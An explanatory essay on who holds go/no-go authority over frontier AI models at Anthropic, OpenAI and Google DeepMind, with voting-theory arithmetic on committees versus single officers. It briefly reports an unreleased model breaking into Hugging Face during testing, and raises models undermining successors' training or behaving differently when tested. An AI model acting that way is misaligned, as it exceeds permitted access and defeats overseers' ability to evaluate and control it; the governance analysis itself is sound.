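# One accountable officer or a safety committee: who should decide whether a frontier AI model goes ahead

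## What is decided, and what does it mean to hold the authority?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the European Union's code of practice for AI companies named OpenAI's o3 among the most advanced models on the market, in a statement hosted on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Newer models have since overtaken it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are three of the companies that build frontier models. For each model, someone at the company has to make the go or no-go decision, which is whether the model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release.

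Most of these companies have set out in advance how they intend to make this decision. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed and notes that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

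Frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities a model could have that would make it dangerous without extra protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with only a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons. A company can set such a threshold years ahead, but somebody needs the authority to decide later whether a particular model has crossed it and whether the safeguards around that model are good enough.

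### Three places to stop

Release is the decision that outsiders notice. Once the public has access, anyone may try to misuse the model, on a scale that no test reproduces. OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model in late September 2026, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Internal use also carries risks. A company's staff often put a model to work before any customer sees it, sometimes with wide access to the company's code and research. Anthropic's policy describes the risk that a model employees rely on heavily could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Once a model reaches certain capability levels, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires review and approval before "high-risk internal deployments", much as it does for releases.

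The earliest point at which a company can stop a model is during training. In August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for good results, and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives two reasons. The first was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack capability. The second was that an unreleased OpenAI model had, during testing, broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No customer had access to that model, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

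The frameworks do not require the same safeguards at all three points. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Google asks for protection against theft of the model if development is to continue, but makes safeguards against misuse a condition only for external deployment.

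Releases and training runs also differ in what happens if nobody acts. A release needs somebody to act, while a training run already under way continues until somebody stops it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says it now thinks structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under such a rule, whoever holds authority over training would have to approve a run before it could continue.

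### One model, from test to decision

Suppose a company has nearly finished training a model called Kestrel. Its testers begin with the dangerous capabilities in the framework, setting Kestrel problems in laboratory biology and in breaking into computer systems. They give it tools and plenty of computing power, since a determined user would do the same. Google calls such tests "early warning evaluations" and pairs them with alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before the model reaches the dangerous level. Kestrel stays well below the alert threshold for cyberattacks but exceeds the one for biology.

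Specialists then write a risk assessment, which covers how somebody could do harm with Kestrel, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, and the residual risk that remains after them. For the more dangerous capabilities, Google also wants a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases too. OpenAI says it is building towards them, but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for those industries.

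The assessment then goes through internal challenge, in which colleagues who did not write it look for weak methods and missing evidence. One points out that the testers gave Kestrel three attempts at each biology problem, when a patient user might make three hundred. The testers repeat the test with more attempts and the score rises, so the authors revise their risk estimate.

The file now goes to whoever decides, who can approve the release, approve it only for a small group of trusted users, or shelve the model. They can also send the testers back for more evidence, or ask for stronger safeguards and look again in a month. Finally, the board of directors receives the decision together with the assessment and the objections to it.

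These steps follow the order Anthropic sets out for its risk reports, but real practice is less tidy. Anthropic's reports come out every three to six months, rather than with each release, and cover all its public models at once. Google makes a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, but repeats it for a later version only if that version has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for the model's safety. This is sensible, since companies update their models constantly. But whoever rules that Kestrel 1.1 is not really a new model has more or less decided to release it, and the officer or committee named in the framework may never review that ruling.

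### Five roles

Kestrel's story includes at least five roles, which people often confuse when they argue about who is "in charge of safety". Some people prepare the evidence, others advise on it, and somebody decides. Somebody else may hold a veto, which is the power to stop a model but not to send it ahead. Other people review the decision afterward.

These roles are easiest to tell apart by what happens when each person says no. If the specialist who drafted the assessment says no, the decision-maker reads a worrying assessment but may still launch Kestrel. If an adviser says no, the decision-maker has to overrule an expert, which is awkward but possible. If the decision-maker says no, Kestrel does not go ahead. Someone with a veto can also stop Kestrel, but could not have launched it alone. If a reviewer says no, Kestrel is already in use, and the only options left are to withdraw it or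 do better next time.

Each of these roles exists in practice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, has an advisory role. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group may recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, and the company's leadership then makes the final decision. A group can also decide. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026). At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision together. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake that elects most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models posing the same dangers anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve. In the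 review role, METR has published outside assessments of several of Anthropic's risk reports.

Decision authority is the power to make the final decision, and a title is poor evidence of it. A "safety committee" that can only make recommendations does not have this power, and neither does a "chief safety officer" whom the chief executive can overrule. Practice can also differ from the written rule. If leaders have never rejected their advisers' recommendation and would be embarrassed to do so, the advisers hold most of the authority, even if the policy gives it to the leaders. An outsider who has read only the framework will usually find this hard to detect.

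### Responsible and accountable

It helps here to distinguish "responsible" from "accountable", though people use the two words almost interchangeably. A person is responsible for a task if it is their job to do it, and accountable for a result if they must explain the decision to somebody entitled to ask and bear some consequence if the explanation is poor.

The tester who ran Kestrel's biology problems is responsible for running them properly. If she did, she has done her job, even if a user later does serious harm with Kestrel. The person who approved the release may not have been careless either, but still has to explain why it looked acceptable at the time. Responsibility is easy to divide because tasks are. According to *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a summary by the security professionals' association ASIS International, the EU code of practice asks companies to allocate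 responsibility for risk at five levels, including the executives and the body that supervises management. Accountability is harder to divide, because it is not obvious what it would mean for each of five people to answer for a fifth of a disaster.

A decision-maker can also be accountable for following procedure, for the outcome, or for both. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review, which its policy limits to whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. A decision-maker could pass such a review and still have released the wrong model, while a reckless approval often turns out fine.

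### Two ways to be wrong

The company can release Kestrel when it is unsafe, or hold it back when it is safe. An unsafe release may injure people who had no say in it, and it can be impossible to undo, because the company cannot recall a stolen copy of the model. The company can reverse a needless delay, but the delay costs it money and deprives people of Kestrel's help without their ever knowing. Needless delays are therefore harder to learn from, because they leave almost no trace, while a bad release can lead to an incident and an inquiry.

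Companies point to a further harm from waiting. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but they worry that Anthropic's response to it, dropping an earlier commitment to pause, makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic's argument goes considerably further than a warning against needless caution, because it is a reason to go ahead with a model that may well be dangerous, on the ground that stopping alone would make things worse.

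Suppose releasing Kestrel would bring a benefit *B* but has a probability *p* of leading to a catastrophe with loss *L*. Release is worth it only if *p* × *L* is smaller than *B*, which means *p* must be smaller than *B*/*L*. If the loss would be ten thousand times as large as the benefit, *p* must be below one in ten thousand. The choice is hard because Kestrel's test results cannot distinguish a probability of one in twenty thousand, which would justify release, from one in two thousand, which would not. People who agree about *p* may also disagree about *B* and *L*, which no laboratory can measure.

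Testing leaves uncertainty even about the simpler matter of what a model can do. Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its framework, Google likewise concedes "some level of subjective analysis" and writes of balancing safety with innovation. Sometimes a company is wrong about its model. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it, according to Constantin's report of the chief scientist's account. A future model may also be able to recognise a test and behave differently in it, a possibility that Anthropic's policy allows for.

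The people who assess the evidence also know what their findings could trigger. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic revised its framework partly because the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The evidence narrows the choice, but a person or group still has to make it, usually with a launch date in mind.

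### The case for one officer and the case for a committee

An accountable officer is a named person who makes or approves the decision and must answer for it. Everyone knows who has the final say, so Kestrel's testers know where to send a late and alarming result, and the board knows whom to summon. One person can also act quickly, which matters most during training, when the run continues while people deliberate, or after an incident at the weekend. More fundamentally, officers who cannot later attribute the approval to a group have a strong reason to read the whole assessment and ask questions that might delay the launch.

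A safety committee is a standing group that reviews the evidence on a model and either advises or decides. Its defenders argue that no single reader is expert in everything an assessment covers. Kestrel's includes virology, network security and whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Several readers with different training should catch more of the assessment's mistakes, and they can challenge each other. A chief executive who badly wants to launch also has to persuade the whole group, including members whose bonuses do not depend on the launch date. A committee also provides continuity, because an officer can resign or fall ill in the week of the decision, while a committee loses its members one at a time and those who remain can recall what the company promised when it approved the model before Kestrel.

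## Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the written rule that most clearly gives one person the decision to release a model. It also has a safety committee, but the committee cannot approve a model. Anthropic has a safety officer, who shares the decision with the chief executive. Google DeepMind has a forum that reviews launches.

### Anthropic: the chief executive and the RSO

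The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is almost as old as safety frameworks themselves. Williams and Freund count the appointment of one among the promises in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the RSO is a member of staff who is responsible for implementing the policy. Anthropic lists six duties and leaves room for others:

- proposing changes to the policy as needed
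- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that somebody may have broken the policy
- making judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies

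At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to approve a model. Both receive the risk report, the internal criticism of it and any outside comments. They then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for deployment or development. These are separate questions, since an adequate assessment may describe a model that nobody should release.

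The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. Suppose the chief executive wants to release Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier, and the RSO does not. The most natural reading is that Kestrel is not released, because the policy gives the determination to both of them and separately makes approval part of the RSO's job. That would be dual approval, a rule under which a model needs the consent of both parties, so either can stop it.

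However, a determined chief executive could read the policy differently and treat the disagreement as another staff dispute to settle. The RSO is an employee, the policy does not specify who appoints or removes the RSO, and nothing in it clearly forbids this reading. The first reading fits the text better, but Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

The board might not hear about such a dispute either. Once the chief executive and the RSO approve a risk report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), along with their decision and the internal criticism. The policy has no such requirement for a report they reject or cannot agree on. This is fairly harmless for a release, since the model stays unreleased during a deadlock, but more worrying for a training run already under way.

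### When Anthropic's board and Trust must agree

Anthropic calls the argument about other companies' models "marginal risk analysis". If this analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve the risk report.

Whether the argument plays a "major role" is a matter of judgement. Suppose Kestrel's report makes two points: the safeguards against biological misuse are strong, and two rival models already give similar help. Two people can approve the report if the safeguards are the main argument, but the board and the Trust must also agree if the main argument is the rivals. The policy does not assign this question to anybody, so it seems to fall to the RSO, who is responsible for interpreting the policy. The RSO would then decide whether others can veto a decision that the RSO helps make. A stricter test would be whether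 the report's conclusion still stands without the argument about rivals.

The Trust gained further powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic's change notes, version 3.2 of the policy lets it request an outside review of a risk report, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. These powers help the Trust stay informed, but they do not let it stop a model. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, by which time the company may well have acted on the approval. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust look at a report, and that it may require this later.

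The rules also have a gap for models released between risk reports. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, but the policy sets out the two-approval procedure only for risk reports. For a release between reports, the clearest rule is the RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions. The chief executive is presumably involved as well, but the policy is less explicit about this than it is for the reports. For some of the more dangerous models that the company starts using internally between reports, the next report must explain retrospectively how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

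Anthropic's employees provide a less formal check on the two decision-makers. At least 200 of them receive the complete risk report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the complete report. Anthropic then restricted access because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Many people can still spot a bad argument in the report, although none of them can stop a model from going ahead.

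Anthropic's rules have moved back and forth since 2023. The 2024 revision gave the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) more duties and added internal criticism and outside expert input. It also moved away from having the board approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the revision, named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, as the new RSO. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Both were insiders who held senior technical jobs at the company while serving as RSO.

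### OpenAI: a committee advises one executive

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, though Constantin traces most of it to December 2023. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds, designating Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattack capability. The decision rules to examine are therefore those in the April 2025 version.

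The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) appeared in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, dates that version to 18 December 2023. By early 2025, OpenAI described the group as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies (OpenAI, 2025).

If Kestrel were an OpenAI model, its test results would go to the SAG in a capabilities report. The group could conclude that Kestrel had or had not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. If Kestrel had crossed one, a second report would cover the safeguards and the remaining risk, and the SAG would use both reports to make its recommendation. Under OpenAI's framework, the group tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

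Every recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". One person therefore makes the final decision to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. The framework does not require OpenAI to name the designated person publicly, so the public may not know whether the chief executive or a delegate approved a particular model.

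The same executive appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, which is reasonable, but a one-year term also makes it easy to drop a member whose advice was unwelcome without dismissing them. The framework doesn't name the members or the chair, so an outsider cannot check how many of them run teams that want to launch the model.

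Even within the committee, one person can decide, because the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". At OpenAI, the decision on Kestrel could therefore depend on two people. The chair settles what the group recommends, and the executive who appointed the chair decides whether to follow the recommendation.

The framework also allows leadership to decide without the SAG, and says the group cannot "filibuster". This prevents the SAG from blocking a model by never finishing its review. Deciding without the SAG is useful in an emergency, when somebody may have to withdraw a model before the group can meet. But the rule also applies to decisions to go ahead. A rule that let leadership stop a model without the SAG, but required the SAG's recommendation before any release, would have kept most of the benefit.

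The SAG does decide some things itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how somebody could cause severe harm with a model. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. In doubtful cases it would therefore decide whether an update such as Kestrel 1.1 needed a review, which may be the most important decision it makes on its own authority.

### What OpenAI's board can do

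The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. It can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI also announced in September 2024 that the SSC could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

These powers are real, but nobody needs the SSC's approval to launch Kestrel. To use them, the committee has to notice a problem, obtain the evidence and act, preferably before the release. If its approval were required, it could stop a model simply by not giving it.

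*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version posted on the forum LessWrong, raised a similar concern that the structure contained no veto points because it treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt symmetrically. It proposed requiring all four groups in the process to sign off on a potentially risky deployment, or on continuing development past a checkpoint. People could still disagree with a plan without vetoing it. The 2025 version of the framework did not adopt this requirement for releases.

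The commentary also argues more generally that a body with the power to overrule another's decisions is "in theory" the one making them. That is right about formal rank, but in practice it depends on whether the overruling body looks at the matter in time. A board that reads about Kestrel a month after launch has not decided to launch it in any useful sense, even if it could have said no. The author seems aware of this, since the same passage discusses how to make sure that the board feels able to overrule decisions.

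### What the legal entities add

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework assigns duties to companies within the group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the EU provider of OpenAI's most capable models and is responsible for complying with the EU code of practice. Its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes.

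A regulator therefore knows which company to pursue if OpenAI breaks the rules. But the document does not change who decides on a release. It refers readers to the older framework's appendix for that, and OpenAI (2026) said when introducing the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The slightly odd result in Europe is that the Irish company is accountable for models that the chief executive, or a delegate, decides to release. Its directors have oversight, but the document gives them no explicit power to refuse a launch.

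The newer framework adds a useful requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Anyone reviewing the decision later can compare those conditions with what happened. This requirement is a form of process accountability, which means having to justify how one reached a decision.

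### OpenAI's vetoes over training

OpenAI has since moved towards vetoes, but for training. Its September 2026 guidelines on safety documentation for training runs also set rules for who reviews the documents. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the review steps.

The training team makes its safety case. Somebody else then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies such as the SSC must have access to the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to check it.

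The guidelines combine these vetoes with individual accountability. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on another Chinese news site, the senior leaders in charge of a training run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews. These leaders include, for example, heads of research and research vice-presidents. The reviewers also include a head of research or a vice-president, so the person who answers for a run may also review it. That person has a good reason to read the safety case carefully, but also a reason to want the run to continue.

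Staff further down the company also have some power to stop training. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts go to the on-call safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, whereas training runs usually continue unless someone stops them.

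OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected to revise them. It is also unclear how they fit with the older framework, which gives leadership "all final decisions". That suggests the chief executive could override a veto from the chief scientist, in which case the veto would amount to strong advice. If the vetoes do bind the chief executive, then oddly the chief scientist can stop Kestrel's training but, on paper, can only object to its release.

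### Google DeepMind: a forum and several councils

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves models, but not the products built on them. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), those products go through separate reviews, some by central risk experts and others by forums for particular kinds of application. If Kestrel were a Google model, the forum would approve Kestrel itself, and other people would later review any browser or assistant that used it.

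Several other bodies at Google are easily confused with the forum because their names suggest a similar role. The AGI Futures Council consists of members of Google's senior management and of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The council advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks, on subjects such as technical safety, security and international standards. Google does not describe it as approving individual models.

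Google DeepMind described two further councils in April 2025. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council, then co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Outsiders know who leads these councils but not who leads the Launch Review forum, which approves releases.

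The councils have at times had a more direct role. The February 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* required the company to draw up a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, and an appropriate governance body had to approve the plan. The framework listed both councils as examples of such a body, along with a compliance council in Google's trust and safety department, and left Google free to choose among them case by case. Neither that version nor the 2026 framework names an officer who must give approval.

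This flexibility is useful because Google reorganises its committees fairly often, and a rule that depends on a particular council would soon be out of date. But it also makes it difficult to hold anyone to account. In describing the forum, Google does not say who sits on it, whether it votes, or whether an executive can overrule it. Google mentions only launches, so it is also unclear whether the forum handles high-risk internal use. Google published its reasons for judging Gemini 3 safe to deploy, but it did so as a company, so an outsider could not tell which people had been persuaded.

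### The three companies side by side

The table sets out the written rules. Its row on stopping a model includes only powers that the companies have specifically described. It therefore leaves out a board's usual power to dismiss a chief executive, and the power Google's management presumably has to overrule a forum inside one of its own divisions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
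| **Who advises?** | Internal experts and critics, usually with some outside comment | The SAG | Expert reviewers; the AGI Futures Council on long-term questions |
| **Who decides on a release?** | The chief executive and the RSO together | The chief executive or a designated person | The Launch Review forum |
| **Who else can stop it?** | The board and the LTBT, if the case leans heavily on other companies' risks | The SSC can delay it and the board can reverse it | No specific power described |
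| **Who can stop training?** | The chief executive and the RSO | Each senior reviewer, under guidelines still being introduced; on-call teams after an alert | No specific person described |
| **Who is told?** | The board and the LTBT after approval; at least 200 staff see the full report | The SSC has access; staff can request a summary | No rule described for individual releases |
| **Who is named?** | The RSO, in a 2024 announcement | No SAG members in the framework | No forum members in the *Progress Report* |

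The companies also differ in how they treat the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. Anthropic sends a decision that relies heavily on this argument to the board and the Trust. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection, but it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's rule, but they do not bring in another decision-maker, so the executive who wants to release the model would also judge whether OpenAI has met them.

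The strength of a decision rule also depends on how it can be changed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides under the standard process. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore relax the framework that is supposed to constrain their own decisions, unless the board steps in.

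If a model reaches the Critical level, the strictest rule in OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The halt doesn't require a committee vote, but someone has to decide when the new standard is good enough. If that standard goes through the ordinary process for updating the framework, leadership makes that decision too.

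### How close is any of them to a pure type?

In a pure officer model, one named person could approve the release of an AI model alone and would answer for the result. In a pure committee model, a group would decide together and no individual could overrule it.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) shares the decision with the chief executive, so the company does not fit the officer model. If Kestrel went wrong, each of them could point out that the other had agreed. But the arrangement also gives the chief executive a colleague whose specific job is to apply the policy and who can refuse, at least on the natural reading of the text.

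OpenAI is much closer to the officer model than to the committee model, because its committee, the SAG, advises an executive who can approve a release against the committee's recommendation or without one. OpenAI is arguably closer to the officer model than Anthropic is. However, people who argue for an accountable safety officer usually mean someone whose main job is safety. At OpenAI, the final decision belongs to the person who also answers for revenue, investors and launch dates, or to that person's delegate. The SAG may still have more influence in practice than the written rule gives it.

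Google DeepMind is the most likely of the three to decide purely by committee, because a forum approves its releases and Google describes no single executive above it. But a group's name is weak evidence of how it decides. The chair of OpenAI's SAG, for example, can settle the group's recommendations alone. If Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has a chair with the same power, one person decides there too, and outsiders do not know who.

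## Does a committee judge a risk better than one person?

On paper, a forum decides at Google DeepMind and one executive decides at OpenAI. How much this difference matters depends first on how often groups and individuals get the answer wrong. Mathematicians studied this question long before AI companies existed, and economists and psychologists have since tested it in experiments, mostly with students.

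### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known argument for groups in 1785. It concerns a vote on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. If all the voters are equally likely to be right, each is right more than half the time, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then the majority is right more often than a single member. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. A single toss can easily land on the wrong side, but the majority of a hundred tosses rarely will.

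The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. There is a right answer to whether Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier, can help a novice make a biological weapon, even if nobody knows it yet. Deciding whether Kestrel is safe enough to release also requires judging how much risk its benefits would justify, and two people can disagree about that without either being mistaken. A committee would therefore do better to vote on the factual question separately. Otherwise one member may vote on what the model can do and another on whether the company can accept a delay, and the combined vote would not settle either question.

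Condorcet's version also treats all mistakes alike, whereas releasing an unsafe model is usually much worse than holding back a safe one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the two mistakes separately. In its model, an organisation's members examine good and bad projects, and a project goes ahead if enough members approve. Requiring more approvals stops more bad projects, but also more good ones.

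### Five judges and one model

Suppose five people at Kestrel's company each object to an unsafe model 70% of the time and to a safe one 20% of the time. If one of them decides alone, the company releases 30% of its unsafe models and holds back 20% of its safe ones.

If all five vote independently and the majority decides, an unsafe model gets through only when at least three people fail to object. The chance that exactly three fail is about 13%, that exactly four fail about 3%, and that all five fail about 0.2%. The committee therefore releases about 16% of unsafe models, roughly half as many as the officer. It also holds back only about 6% of safe models. An officer could not achieve both results by being stricter, because that would catch more unsafe models but also hold back more safe ones.

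Larger committees do better still, although each extra member adds less. With the same error rates, three judges would release about 22% of the unsafe models and nine would release about 10%.

### How many objections should stop a model?

The company could instead let any one of the five stop a model. An unsafe model would then get through only if all five missed the danger, which happens about 0.2% of the time. But the company would also hold back 67% of its safe models, because one mistaken objection is enough to stop a model. It would probably start looking for ways around the rule.

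Suppose one model in ten is unsafe. The best rule then depends on how the harm from an unsafe release compares with the benefit of a safe one. If the harm is ten times the benefit, a simple majority does best. At fifty times, two objections should be enough to stop a model, and above about 130 times, one should. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a company should lean towards requiring more than a majority if approving every project unexamined would do more harm than good on average, and if its judges are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one.

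If all five judges approve a model, the chance that it is unsafe falls from one in ten to about one in 1,200. If an unsafe model means a catastrophe, that is still well above the earlier limit of one in ten thousand, so no voting rule among these five people could justify the release. The company would need better tests or stronger safeguards.

If three approvals are enough, enlarging a committee from five members to nine makes approval easier, because more people might say yes. Sah and Stiglitz show that the required number of approvals should rise as a committee grows, though by less than the number of new members.

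They also compare committees with two other arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project moves up through levels, any of which can reject it. The error rates are the same as for a committee that needs unanimous approval. A hierarchy takes longer because people examine the project in turn, but it saves effort because the upper levels never see projects that the lower ones have rejected. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it. None of the three AI companies describes its process this way, but a team that can keep taking a rejected model to new reviewers has more or less created a polyarchy. With five such reviewers, an unsafe model would get through 83% of the time.

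### When the judges share a mistake

These figures depend heavily on the judges making their mistakes independently, which a secret ballot does not guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can have common causes even when the voters never influence each other. The voters may have read the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room. Five judges who read Kestrel's risk assessment in separate offices can all believe the same faulty test.

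Suppose that half the time the five judges are effectively one judge, so they are either all right or all wrong. The majority then releases about 23% of unsafe models instead of 16%. Adding members hardly helps, because even a committee of a thousand could not get that rate below 15%.

Shared mistakes matter much more when any one objection can stop a model. They raise the share of unsafe models that are released from 0.2% to 15%. After five approvals, the chance that a model is unsafe is about one in 35, rather than one in 1,200. A company that treats five approvals as five independent checks could therefore be far too confident that a model is safe.

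| Who can stop the model? | Unsafe models released, independent judges | Safe models held back, independent judges | Unsafe models released, judges alike half the time | Safe models held back, judges alike half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Any two of five | 3% | 26% | 17% | 23% |
| Any one of five | 0.2% | 67% | 15% | 44% |

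Some dangers are so hard to spot that most judges will miss them. For example, a model might recognise a test and behave well in it, so that each judge objects only 40% of the time. A lone officer would then miss the danger 60% of the time, but a committee of five independent judges deciding by majority would miss it 68% of the time. The majority does worse because each member is more likely to miss the danger than to notice it. If one objection could stop the model, the same committee would miss the danger only 8% of the time. A veto is therefore most valuable against dangers that few people notice, provided those few are willing to use it.

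Committee members also differ in ability. On a question about viruses, suppose a virologist recognises an unsafe model 95% of the time and each of four colleagues does so 60% of the time. Their majority vote recognises it only about 80% of the time, so the company would do better to ask only the virologist. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* discusses a similar result from experiments on judgements of perception. Deciding together helped pairs of people with similar ability but hurt pairs with unequal ability. A safety committee's members will differ in ability on almost every question, since the virologist is probably no expert on network security. These differences are a good reason to consult several specialists, but a weaker reason to give them equal votes on everything.

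### Committees that set interest rates

The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, thought its interest-rate committee was slow to change course. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested whether groups are slower than individuals by having Princeton students run a simulated economy.

The students had to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% over twenty simulated quarters by changing the interest rate. At some point in the first ten quarters, a lasting shock hit the economy, and small random movements helped to hide it. The students had to notice the shock and move the rate in the right direction. Each student played twenty rounds alone, and each of the twenty groups of five played twenty rounds together.

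The groups scored 88.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 85.3 for individuals. Their first change to the interest rate was in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals. Blinder and Morgan also ran a simpler experiment, in which students drew coloured balls from an electronic urn and guessed which colour had become more common. Groups were right 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%. The gap narrowed with practice, to 2.9 percentage points when the researchers left out the early rounds.

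The improvement is much smaller than Condorcet's theorem implies. If five people each err 15.7% of the time, independently of one another, their majority should err only about 3% of the time, but the groups in the two experiments erred about 10% of the time. One likely reason is that the five members watched the same screen, so an unlucky run of figures misled them all.

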